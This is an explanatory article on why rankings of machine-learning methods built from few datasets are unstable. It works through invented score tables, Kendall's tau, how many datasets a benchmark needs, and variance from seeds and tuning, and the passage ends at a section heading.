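# Ranking many learning methods across many datasets: why small comparisons give unstable results

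## What does it mean to rank learning methods across datasets?

A machine-learning method is a general-purpose program. The same one can learn to flag fraudulent payments from one table of records and to predict crop yields from another, so people who invent methods or choose among them want to know how well each works on many problems. To find out, researchers usually run a benchmark, in which they score several methods on each dataset in a collection and publish a ranking from best to worst. The ranking depends on which datasets are in the collection, and if there are only a few, a different few might well produce a different ranking.

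The practice spread once datasets became easy to share. In 1987 David Aha and graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, opened a public archive, the UCI repository, and comparisons on a selection of its datasets became routine. Statistical practice was slower to develop. The usual reference is still Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), which reviewed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that compared methods by a performance score. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of them used some explicit procedure to compare the methods overall. Demšar recommended a small set of significance tests based on ranks, and these became common in later work.

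The collections have grown since then. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017), in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites*, complained that every study still chose its own datasets, often without explaining how, and offered a fixed suite of 72. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing those with problems such as duplication, data that was not really tabular, or tasks with no real application. According to *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a newer method, TabArena still had 51 datasets in November 2026, with 38 for classification (predicting a category) and 13 for regression (predicting a number). *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a larger companion, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets selected from 1,128 candidates.

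### Learners, splits and the score table

A learner is a whole learning method, such as a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or a neural network together with its training recipe, rather than the finished predictor it produces. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs one accurate classifier, which it can train before the instrument ships. A company that sells an email program that keeps learning to recognize each user's junk mail needs a good learner, because the training will happen later, on messages the company has never seen. Rankings across datasets are mostly useful to people in the email company's position.

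Most learners have adjustable choices, called hyperparameters, and a configuration is one setting of all of them. Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a decision-tree program. The first keeps the minimum number of examples in a leaf at zero, while for the second Demšar picked the best of nine values separately for each dataset. The tuned version scored higher on 10 of 14 datasets and lower on two.

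Here, a dataset is a table with one row per case, such as a patient or a payment, and a column that the learning method has to predict from the others. A metric turns the predictions into a single number. Below, we use the simplest metric, accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct.

A learner could memorise answers it has already seen, so the researcher splits the rows. The researcher fits the predictor on training rows, chooses among configurations using validation rows, and computes the score on test rows kept hidden until the end. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues tried a default configuration and 200 random ones for most of their 16 learners. They compared the configurations by cross-validation, cutting the training rows into eight parts and holding out each part in turn. They repeated the whole procedure on 9 different splits into training and test rows, or on 30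 for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows. The computing took about 15 years of machine time.

Testing learners on many datasets produces a table of scores, with one row per dataset and one column per learner. *FTFM* (2026) includes such a table for five learners on the 98 classification datasets of BeyondArena. The learner with the lowest error varies by dataset. For example, TabPFN-3 has the lowest error of the five on a dataset about voting and the highest on one about employees' access rights at Amazon.

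Ranking learners across datasets resembles a tournament in which each dataset is a match. TabArena ranks its learners by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. The researcher runs each learner on a dataset separately and compares the scores afterwards. The comparison is offline, meaning that the data are already stored, the right answers are known, and nothing in the world depends on the predictions. An online trial would instead run the learners on new data, such as the payments arriving today.

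An offline tournament can be sparse in two ways. It may have few datasets, which makes the score table short, or some learners may be unable to run on every dataset, which leaves cells empty. For example, TabPFNv2, one of the learners in TabArena's first edition, accepts at most 10,000 training rows, 500 features (columns to predict from) and, for classification, ten classes, so it has no score on datasets that exceed any of these limits.

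### A small table with three leaders

The following invented score table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four learners on six datasets. "Boosting" stands for boosted trees, a learner that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Dataset (invented) | Forest | Boosting | Network | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 89 | 90 | 91 | 85 |
| Clinic | 81 | 82 | 84 | 78 |
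| Churn | 75 | 76 | 77 | 70 |
| Crops | 87 | 88 | 81 | 83 |
| Spam | 95 | 93 | 88 | 90 |
| Sensors | 74 | 65 | 60 | 64 |
| Mean score | 83.5 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| Average rank | 2.17 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Datasets won | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The mean score is the column total divided by six, so Forest's is 501/6 = 83.5. The average rank is the mean of a learner's positions in the six rows. Forest comes third, third, third, second, first and first, which adds up to 13, so its average rank is 13/6, or about 2.17. The last line counts each learner's first places.

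Three of the four learners can rank first, depending on the measure. Forest has the best mean because of Sensors, where it beats Boosting by 9 points; Boosting is a point better on four of the other five datasets. Boosting has the best average rank because it never finishes below second. Network wins the most datasets, by a point or two each time, and comes last on all the others.

Suppose the researcher had used another dataset, Flights, instead of Sensors, and that Boosting scores 72 on it, Forest 71, Linear 66 and Network 65. Boosting's mean becomes 83.5 and Forest's 83.0, so the leader on mean score changes. Or suppose the researcher had kept Sensors but replaced Loans with a dataset on which Forest comes first, Linear second, Network third and Boosting last. Forest then leads on all three lines. In both cases, the other five datasets and all the scores on them are unchanged.

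Kendall's tau expresses the agreement between two rankings as a number. Take every pair of learners, find the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, double it, and subtract the result from 1:

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs are in opposite order, as expected on average if the names were shuffled. Four learners make six pairs. Replacing Sensors with Flights reverses one pair, Forest and Boosting, in the ranking by mean score, so tau between the old and new rankings is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. One set of 24 scores gives both the order by average rank (Boosting, Forest, Network, Linear) and the order by datasets won (Network, Forest, Boosting, Linear). These two orders differ on three pairs, so their tau is 0.

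### Three questions a ranking may answer

People who publish or read a ranking may have any of three questions in mind, and they often don't say which.

One question is which learner did best on these datasets. Once the metric and the way of summarizing scores are fixed, answering it takes little more than arithmetic. That answer is enough for someone who cares only about these datasets. For example, a bank that has six loan portfolios and doesn't plan to add more can read it directly from the results table.

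More often, the claim extends beyond the datasets in the study, as when a paper says its new method "performs better on real data". *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues, 2013) defines what this claim would have to mean: the datasets are random draws from an area of application, and the new method has lower expected error over the whole area. The best learner is then the one with the best mean performance over a population of datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, takes the same view and estimates how close its own ranking is to the "oracle" ranking on the full population.

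The weak point is the assumption that datasets are drawn at random. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) compares datasets to the patients in a clinical trial and learning methods to the treatments. Sick people tend to seek out a doctor, so a trial can sample from those patients. Datasets mostly have no register, so researchers use what repositories and earlier papers offer. The population ranking is therefore partly an idealisation, because a convenience sample may represent a different population from the one named in the paper's title.

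The remaining question is which learner is most likely to win on the next dataset. Painsky (2026) argues in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* that this is the natural question for someone about to deploy a learner, and gives an example with three learners and five datasets. One learner comes first once and second four times, while another comes first twice and third three times. The steadier learner has the better average rank (1.8 against 2.2) but half as many wins. The invented table shows the same conflict between average performance and number of wins. If its six datasets are typical, the best simple guess is that Network will win on the next one about half the time, more often than any other learner. Yet its mean score is 3.3 points below Forest's. Network would be the better choice for a contest that pays only for first place, but Forest would be better for a company that loses money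 with every wrong prediction.

### The dataset as the unit of evidence

Both the population mean and the next winner concern datasets that are not in the study. Dietterich described the problem as predicting which of two learners will do better on new domains, and thought it "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". It is difficult because evidence about one dataset carries over poorly to another. Boulesteix and colleagues give the example of two well-known gene-activity datasets, one from 38 leukaemia patients and one from 76 breast cancer patients. Even if we measured a learner's error on the leukaemia data perfectly, we would learn nothing about its error on the breast cancer data unless we assumed that the two were somehow alike.

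The observed gap between two learning methods varies for two reasons. One is measurement noise, since different training and test rows from the same source would have given a slightly different gap. The other is that the true gap differs from dataset to dataset. More testing on the same datasets reduces the noise, but only adding datasets reduces the uncertainty caused by differences between them.

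In the invented table, Forest's lead over Boosting on the six datasets is −1, −1, −1, −1, +2 and +9 points, with a mean of 1.17. The standard error of a mean is roughly how far the mean would typically be from the true value in a fresh sample. Its estimate is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of their number, which here is 4.02/√6, or 1.64 points. The mean lead is smaller than its standard error, so these six datasets give little reason to think that Forest is better in general.

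Suppose, however, that each dataset has 10,000 test rows, and that somebody treats the 60,000 predictions as the sample. The standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the same lead of 1.17 points now looks overwhelming. This calculation is valid for the narrow question. It shows that Forest had the higher mean accuracy on these six datasets and that other test rows from the same six sources would very probably have given the same result, but it doesn't show how Forest would perform on a seventh dataset.

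A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. If neither learner had any edge, each of the six gaps could just as easily have gone the other way. That gives 64 equally likely patterns of plus and minus, and in 54 of them the mean gap is at least 1.17 points in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 54/64, or 0.84, so a lead as large as Forest's would be common even if there were no real difference. Because this calculation assumes no difference, 0.84 cannot also be the probability that the two learners are equally good, a misreading that Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) warn against in *Time for a Change*.

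Demšar therefore uses "sample size" to mean the number of datasets, not the number of rows or repeated splits, and notes that it can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) counts 51 datasets and 816 splits in TabArena, a large benchmark, because Erickson and colleagues divided every dataset into training and test rows at least nine times. The repeated splits make each score steadier, but the sample size for a claim about tabular data in general is still 51.

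## How many datasets does a stable ranking need?

The number of datasets needed to rank two learners stably depends on the average gap between them and on how much that gap varies across datasets. An appendix to *STRABLE* works out this relation and extends it to a whole ranking and to first place.

### Ordering two learners

The model in the appendix splits each score into parts:

score = learner's mean + affinity with the dataset + noise

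The mean is the learner's average over the population of datasets. The affinity is how much better or worse the learner suits this dataset than the average one. For example, a linear model does well on a table where the outcome rises steadily with each column, and badly on one where the outcome jumps at certain thresholds. Noise is everything else, including luck in the split between training and test rows.

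Now subtract one learner's score from another's on the same dataset. Anything that makes the dataset equally hard for both cancels out. What remains is the true mean gap, plus a difference in affinity and a difference in noise, both of which average zero over the population. Call the standard deviation of these two differences together v:

v² = variance of the difference in affinity + 2σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The variance σ² counts twice because each of the two scores has its own noise.

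Averaging over N independently drawn datasets leaves the true gap unchanged and shrinks the standard deviation of the rest to v/√N. The study orders the pair correctly if the observed mean gap has the same sign as the true one. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

chance of the correct order = Φ(r × √N)

where r is the gap-to-noise ratio, meaning the true mean gap divided by v. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

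Suppose Forest is 1 point more accurate than Boosting on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets. Then r is 0.2. With 10 datasets, r√N is 0.63 and the chance of the correct order is 74%. The chance rises to 92% with 50 datasets and 98% with 100. For a 95% chance, 0.2 × √N must equal 1.645, because Φ(1.645) = 0.95. So √N is about 8.22 and N is about 68.

| Gap-to-noise ratio | Correct with 10 datasets | Correct with 50 | Correct with 100 | Datasets needed for 95% |
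|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 92% | 98% | 68 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 76% | 84% | 271 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 64% | 69% | 1,083 |

Halving the ratio r roughly quadruples the number of datasets N in the last column, because r√N must stay at 1.645 and so √N has to double. The bottom row is not currently achievable for tabular data, since it requires more datasets than the whole pool from which Erickson and colleagues selected TabArena's 51.

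The formula also gives the smallest difference that a benchmark of a given size can reliably detect. With 51 datasets, two methods are ranked in the correct order 95% of the time only if their ratio is at least 0.23. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points, a ratio of 0.23 is a true difference of about 1.2 points.

Repeated train-test splits reduce only the noise, so they cannot reduce the number of datasets needed below a certain limit. Suppose the 5 points combine standard deviations of 4 points from affinity and 3 points from noise (4² + 3² = 5²). Even if endless repetition removed all the noise, v would still be 4 points. The ratio would rise from 0.2 to 0.25, and the number of datasets needed would fall from 68 to 44.

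### How large the ratio is in practice

*Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared the two methods on 243 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, using default settings. (Logistic regression is a linear method that predicts the probability of a "yes".) The forest was more accurate by 2.9 percentage points on average, and the gap had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The ratio of the average gap to its standard deviation is therefore about 0.43, and 15 datasets would be enough to order this pair correctly 95% of the time.

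The same study's results can be used to check the bell-curve assumption. With a single dataset, the formula gives the forest a Φ(0.43), or 67%, chance of winning, and it won on 69% of the datasets. On the study's other two metrics, the formula gives 68% and 69%, and the forest won on about 72% for both. The formula is slightly low each time, probably because the gaps are lopsided, as logistic regression won only by small margins. A single dataset is the hardest case for the bell curve because no averaging smooths out an irregular distribution.

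Putting two learners in the correct order takes fewer datasets than showing that they differ significantly. Couronné and colleagues give the usual formula for planning a significance test, which comes to about 7.85/r² datasets for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of 2 points with a standard deviation of 10, so that r is again 0.2, they get 197 datasets, almost three times the 68 in the table. The test needs more datasets because the observed gap must be at least about two standard errors from zero to be significant, whereas the order is correct whenever the gap is on the right side of zero. With 68 datasets and an r of 0.2, a study would get the order right 95% of the time but find a significant difference only about 38% of the time.

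Published studies have often been much smaller. Boulesteix and colleagues examined comparisons of classifiers for gene-activity data. They assumed a 3-point difference in error rate and a standard deviation of 7 points, which they describe as common in that field, and calculated that a study needs 43 datasets for an 80% chance of a significant result. Most of the comparisons they examined used between 2 and 11 datasets, with two exceptions that used 22 and 65. Under the same assumptions, a study has a 73% chance of ranking two classifiers correctly with 2 datasets and a 92% chance with 11, although an 11-dataset study would find a significant difference less than a third of the time.

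A researcher planning a study doesn't know r and can't estimate it precisely from a small pilot. In the invented table of the previous section, Forest led Boosting by 1.17 points on six datasets, with a standard deviation of 4.02, which gives an estimated ratio of 0.29. If that estimate were exact, 33 datasets would be enough. But with only six datasets, its standard error is about 0.4. The true ratio could easily be 0.05, which would require more than a thousand datasets, or negative, which would mean Boosting is the better learner.

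### From one pair to a whole ranking

Kendall's tau counts pairs, so the result for one pair extends to a ranking. Suppose a study has probability p of ordering a given pair of methods correctly. The pair adds 1 to the count when the order is correct and subtracts 1 when it is wrong, so on average it contributes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The expected tau between the study's ranking and the population ranking is the average of 2p − 1 over all pairs.

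Take four learners spaced evenly, with a ratio of 0.2 between neighbours. Of the six pairs, three have a ratio of 0.2, two have 0.4 and one has 0.6. With 50 datasets, the values of 2p − 1 are 0.843, 0.995 and almost exactly 1, so the expected tau is

(3 × 0.843 + 2 × 0.995 + 1) / 6 = 0.92

With 10 datasets, tau is only 0.66. Even at a tau of 0.92, each of the three neighbouring pairs has an 8% chance of being reversed, so the published order of these four learners may contain an error almost a quarter of the time.

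If a second team builds its own benchmark from N other datasets in the same population, the two rankings will usually agree with each other less than either agrees with the population ranking. Suppose each benchmark orders a pair of learners correctly with probability p = 0.92. Each benchmark then disagrees with the population 8% of the time. The two disagree with each other when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 15%, of the time. In general, the benchmarks disagree with each other 2p times as often as either disagrees with the population. This factor is 1 when p = 0.5 and approaches 2 as p approaches 1. For the four learners above, two benchmarks of 50 datasets would have an expected tau of 0.85 with each other, against 0.92 with the population.

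This matters because nobody has scored learners on the whole population, so only the agreement between benchmarks can be measured. STRABLE scored 445 pipelines on 108 tables. Each pipeline combines a way of turning text into numbers with a learner, and counts as one learner in the ranking. STRABLE repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of tables, ranked the pipelines on each set and computed tau. With 54 tables in each set, the most that 108 tables allow, tau averaged about 0.86, so the two sets ranked about 7% of the pairs of pipelines in opposite order. STRABLE then fitted the theoretical curve to the results for sets of up to 54 tables and extended it to 108, which predicts a tau of about 0.90 between two benchmarks of that size.

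To estimate agreement with the population ranking, the researchers needed a typical value for the factor 2p. Most of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from nearly tied pairs, and if their small gap-to-noise ratios are evenly spread, the factor averages the square root of 2, or about 1.41. This matches the value the researchers estimated from their own scores. Dividing the disagreement between benchmarks by 1.41 gives an estimated tau with the population ranking of 0.86 for 27 tables, 0.90 for 54 and 0.93 for all 108. A tau of 0.93 means that about 3.5% of pairs in the published ranking are in the wrong order. If that rate holds for all 98,790 pairs of the 445 pipelines, about 3,400 are in the wrong order.

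The estimates improve slowly. The disagreement with the population (1 minus tau) is 0.137, 0.097 and 0.069 at the three sizes, so doubling the number of tables reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4. Halving it would take four times as many tables, or 432 instead of 108. The appendix proves that the disagreement eventually falls exponentially, but only once the benchmark is large enough to separate even the closest pair. Until then, the estimated order of some pairs is still nearly random. As N grows, the pairs with larger ratios settle first, while those with ratios below roughly 1/√N remain unsettled. With hundreds of similar pipelines, there are always many pairs in that range.

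Far fewer datasets can be enough for the easier task of reproducing the ranking from a large benchmark. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) found that five well-chosen datasets for classifying time series gave a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. (Spearman's correlation also measures agreement between rankings, and 0.95 would typically correspond to a tau of about 0.8.) The 112 datasets are a fixed list that includes the chosen five, and the paper leaves the wider population of datasets out of its scope. The result can save a lot of computing for someone who trusts the full benchmark. It doesn't show that five datasets are enough to rank learners on new problems, because any error in the ranking from the 112 datasets is part of the target. The choice of datasets also mattered less for recommender systems, where, with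 30 datasets, selection methods did little better than picking at random.

### First place

Many readers only care about who comes first. The best learner fails to come first if at least one rival beats it, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances for each rival. Statisticians call this the union bound. With k learners there are k − 1 rivals, so

chance of a wrong winner ≤ (k − 1) × Φ(−r₁ × √N)

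where r₁ is the smallest gap-to-noise ratio between the best learner and any rival. (*STRABLE* gives twice this amount, because its bound is for two benchmarks naming different winners.)

If a study compares ten learners on 100 datasets, and the ratio between the best learner and its hardest rival is 0.2, each rival has at most a 2.3% chance of finishing ahead of the best. The chance that at least one of the nine rivals does so is at most 20%. To bring that bound below 5%, the study needs 162 datasets, compared with 68 if there were only one rival.

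The bound is cautious because it treats all nine rivals as if they were as close to the best learner as the hardest one. If the ten learners are instead evenly spaced, with a ratio of 0.2 between neighbours, almost all of the risk comes from the second-best learner. The nine rivals' actual chances of finishing ahead of the best learner then add up to less than 5% from 69 datasets on. Getting the full order right is harder, because all nine neighbouring pairs have to be correct. The same kind of sum guarantees a 95% chance of that only from 162 datasets on.

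Identifying the winner can take fewer datasets than getting the full order right, and never takes more, because a correct full ranking has the correct winner. How many fewer depends on which two learners are closest. If two learners in the middle of the table have a ratio of 0.05, ordering them correctly 95% of the time takes 1,083 datasets, but their closeness hardly affects the number needed to identify the winner. If the closest pair is the winner and a rival, identifying the winner may take as many datasets as getting the full order right.

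The same kind of bound is standard in a branch of statistics that studies how to find the best of several simulated systems with as few runs as possible. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) uses one in a procedure that adds simulation runs in stages and recalculates the bound after each stage. The user can also set a margin, so that choosing the wrong system counts as an error only if it is worse than the best by more than the margin. A margin makes sense for learners too, because when two learners take a thousand datasets to separate, the choice between them often makes little difference to the user's average accuracy.

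A weaker learner can be harder to rank correctly against the winner than the second-best learner is. In an example from *STRABLE*, the second-best learner trails the winner by 0.05 on average, and a weaker one trails by 0.20. The second-best learner has similar affinities to the winner's, so the gap between them is fairly steady. The weaker learner has very different affinities, and its gap varies five times as much from dataset to dataset. Since its average gap is only four times as large, its ratio of average gap to variation is four-fifths that of the second-best learner. If the ratio is 0.2 for the second-best learner, it is 0.16 for the weaker one, and ranking the weaker one correctly takes 106 datasets instead of 68.

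In *HARENA*, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a comparison of 19 learners that recognise activities such as walking from wearable sensors. Over 29 datasets, a neural network called CNN-HAR had the best mean score, 74.4 out of 100. Another network, TinyHAR, was 0.8 points behind on average and scored higher than CNN-HAR on 12 datasets. Random forest was 4.4 points behind, yet scored higher than CNN-HAR on 11. The forest was either among the best learners or well behind them, depending mostly on how many sensor channels the dataset had. Working backwards through the formula from these win counts gives gap-to-noise ratios of about 0.2 for TinyHAR and 0.3 for the forest. These ratios are rough, with only 29 datasets, but they are much closer to each other than the mean gaps are.

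### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas assume that datasets are drawn independently and at random from the population, but researchers mostly use the datasets they can find. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that even what counts as one dataset is unclear, because people split, merge and preprocess datasets in ways that have no equivalent for patients. They conclude that researchers should read benchmark results as conditional on where the datasets came from.

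Comparing disjoint subsets can't detect a bias in the sources. STRABLE's 108 tables come from 33 sources, and both halves of every split draw on the same sources. If a certain kind of table is overrepresented in those sources, it is overrepresented in both halves, and the two rankings agree for that reason. The tau of 0.93 therefore estimates agreement with the ranking on tables of the kind these researchers would collect. Related datasets also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

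The simplest version of the model gives every score the same amount of noise. The version with affinities is more realistic because it lets v differ from pair to pair, but it still treats each pair's gaps as draws from a single bell curve. Real datasets differ widely in how far they spread the learners apart. In the activity benchmark, the standard deviation of the scores across learners was about 3 points on one dataset and 16 on another. When a study averages raw scores, one dataset like the second can outweigh many like the first. In an extreme case from the invented table, Forest has the higher mean but loses to Boosting on four of six datasets. Under a bell curve, the learner with the higher true mean should win on more than half of all datasets. The bell curve approximates the average gap better as N grows, but the percentages in the table above are only a rough guide when there are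 five or ten datasets and one has a very large gap.

The figures for the full collection depend most on extrapolation. STRABLE could measure agreement only between sets of up to 54 tables. The tau of 0.90 between two benchmarks of 108 tables comes from extending the fitted curve, and the 0.93 with the population also depends on the factor of 1.41. Varying that factor between its limits of 1 and 2 would change the second estimate only within the range 0.90 to 0.95. All the splits also reuse the same 108 tables. Repeating the split many times gives a steadier average for this collection, but it can't show how much the result would change with another one.

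Burzer and colleagues applied the same method to the activity benchmark, drawing 2,000 pairs of disjoint subsets of its datasets at each size and ranking 17 learners on both. The median tau was 0.21 between two single datasets, 0.52 between sets of 5, 0.63 between sets of 10 and 0.68 between sets of 14. For 5% of the pairs of single datasets, tau was below −0.16, meaning the two rankings disagreed on the order of more pairs of learners than they agreed on. Many published comparisons use fewer than 14 datasets, and even at that size the median tau means that about one pair of learners in six changed order.

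These numbers look much worse than STRABLE's, but most of the difference may come from the number of datasets. If the disagreement kept shrinking with the square root of N, going from 14 datasets to 54 would reduce it from 0.32 to about 0.16. Tau would then be about 0.84, close to the 0.86 that STRABLE reports for text tables. The match is partly luck, because the two studies cover different kinds of data and different learners, and one reports a median where the other reports a mean. Still, it suggests the square-root rule is a reasonable guide within this range.

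### Why the number depends on the learners

No number of datasets is enough for every comparison, because gap-to-noise ratios depend as much on the learners as on the data. Burzer and colleagues left two of their 19 learners out of the stability analysis because both scored so low everywhere that they "would inflate the agreement". The remaining 17 learners form 136 pairs. Adding two that always come last, in the same order, creates 35 more pairs on which all subsets agree. A tau of 0.68 then becomes (136 × 0.68 + 35) / 171, or about 0.75. When Burzer and colleagues split the datasets at random into groups of 15 and 14 and ranked all 19 learners, they found a median tau of 0.77 for one version of the data and 0.73 for the other. Two very weak learners thus make a benchmark look more reliable without helping a reader choose among the good ones.

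Close rivals have the opposite effect. With 50 datasets, a study of the ten evenly spaced learners has at most about an 8% chance of naming the wrong winner. Adding an eleventh learner that trails the best one with a ratio of only 0.05 raises that chance to at least 36%, because the new learner will finish ahead of the best one 36% of the time. This happens even though the datasets and the original ten learners' scores stay the same.

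The mean gap can be small without the ratio being small. Two versions of one learner tend to do well and badly on the same datasets, so their affinities nearly cancel when we subtract the scores. If one version is better by 0.25 points on average and the gap varies by only 1.25 points, the ratio is 0.2, and 68 datasets are enough to order them, the same number as for the 1-point gap between Forest and Boosting.

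A recommended number of datasets therefore applies only to the field and learners it came from. For detecting anomalies, such as fraudulent payments, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, recommend at least 200 datasets, while noting that the gains from adding more level off. In computational chemistry, where researchers rank methods of calculating molecular properties on sets of reference values, *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) concludes that it is "practically impossible" to predict how large a set must be for a stable ranking, because this depends on the number of methods and what they are like. Chemists often rank in stages, first picking the best method within each family and then comparing only those winners. This leaves fewer pairs to get wrong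 in the final ranking, although a mistake within a family can still send the wrong method forward.

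## What else moves a ranking besides the number of datasets?

The formulas so far cover only two disturbances, affinity and noise, and both average out as the number of datasets grows. Other disturbances don't average out, because they shift the results in the same direction on every dataset. For example, if a researcher uses the same poor configuration for one learner on every dataset, that learner does worse than it should on all of them.

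### Dividing up the variance

Suppose a researcher compares two learners on N datasets, using K configurations of each learner and making R runs per learner on every dataset. Each run has its own random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing the seed changes a neural network's starting weights or the trees in a forest, and usually also which rows end up in the test set. The observed mean gap then varies around the true gap with

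variance = A²/N + C²/K + S²/(N × R)

Here A is the standard deviation of the gap from dataset to dataset, which comes from affinity. C is how much the gap, averaged over all datasets, typically changes from one choice of configurations to another. S is how much the gap changes from seed to seed on a single dataset. (A fuller version has another part for configurations that suit some datasets better than others, which shrinks with both N and K.)

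Adding datasets shrinks the first and last parts of the variance, while adding seeds shrinks only the last. The middle part, C²/K, shrinks only when the researcher tries more configurations. As N grows, the variance therefore approaches C²/K instead of zero, and adding datasets eventually stops making the ranking more stable.

To estimate how much each source of variation contributes, a researcher needs repeated runs and a model that fits a separate variance for each source, as in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023).

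Whether C belongs in the formula depends on the claim. Someone who compares two learners at their default settings, and says so, can leave it out, because the defaults are part of what is being compared. Someone who claims that one learner is better in general needs it. Tuning each learner separately on every dataset is a middle case. The luck of each search is then mostly independent, so its variance shrinks with N, but a badly chosen search range still affects all the datasets together. (Tuning also biases scores upward, which is a separate problem.)

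### A budget of 100 runs

Take the learners from the previous section, with a true gap of 1 point, 4 points of variation from affinity and 3 points from noise. The researcher can afford 100 runs of each learner. If configurations don't matter, 10 datasets with 10 seeds each give a variance of

16/10 + 9/100 = 1.69

The standard deviation is 1.3 points, and the chance of ordering the learners correctly is Φ(1/1.3), or 78%. With 50 datasets and 2 seeds each, the variance is

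16/50 + 9/100 = 0.41

The standard deviation falls to 0.64 points, and the chance of the correct order rises to 94%. The seeds contribute 0.09 to the variance in both cases because the total number of runs is the same. With 10 datasets, even an unlimited number of seeds would only reduce the variance from 1.69 to 1.60.

Now suppose that the choice of configurations also moves the gap, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

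| 100 runs of each learner | Part from datasets | Part from configurations | Part from seeds | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 datasets, 10 seeds, 1 configuration | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 73% |
| 50 datasets, 2 seeds, 1 configuration | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 80% |
| 100 datasets, 1 seed, 1 configuration | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 50 datasets, 2 configurations with a seed each | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 85% |

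With one configuration, doubling the number of datasets from 50 to 100 adds barely one percentage point, and the chance cannot exceed 84% however many datasets are used. If the second run on each dataset tests a second configuration instead of a second seed for the first, the chance rises by 5 points without extra computation.

The calculation leaves out the work of finding and cleaning a dataset, which can easily take more effort than the computing. According to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), researchers usually choose the number of datasets based on what is available or what their resources allow, not on statistics. Adding seeds takes only machine time, which may be why studies with few datasets often have many seeds.

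Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same kind of ceiling in rankings of AI agents. To work as an agent, a language model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. In the formula, the model is the learner, the scaffold is the configuration and the tasks are the datasets. Hardy and colleagues measured reliability as the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that unlimited testing would give. Across 22 benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves.

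The nine benchmarks in their main collection had only two or three scaffolds each. The researchers calculated that with so few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are projections from a fitted statistical model. As in the example of 100 runs, a model's advantage on one benchmark applies to all of that benchmark's tasks, so only more benchmarks can average it out.

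### How much seeds and tuning matter

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the sources of variance on five deep-learning tasks, including image classification and judging the sentiment of sentences. They varied each source of randomness 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as changing a network's starting weights. They also repeated the whole search for a good configuration 20 times, which on average caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights. The combined variation was about as large as the typical improvement that a new paper reports over the previous best result.

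Because tuning is expensive, researchers commonly tune once and then retrain the chosen configuration with several seeds. The scores from these runs are correlated, since all of them share the good or bad luck of one search. If k runs each have variance V and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their mean is

V/k + ρV × (k − 1)/k

The first part vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 runs are only as informative as about 5 independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights were worth about two independent runs on the task where this method worked best. When the runs varied in everything except the tuning, they were worth between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070. They therefore recommend varying as many sources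 of variation as possible in each run.

Their measurements concern one dataset at a time, so the effect of the seed doesn't average out across datasets. Ranking over N datasets divides the seed's part of the variance by N, so one seed per dataset may be enough. Seeds matter more when the learners are nearly equal and the study has little else to average over. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four variants of a tool that splits a neural network's internal activity into simpler features, with three seeds each and nine snapshots during training. On two standard scores, differences between variants made up only 9% and 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the seeds and the timing of the snapshots.

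### Seven anomaly detectors on 690 datasets

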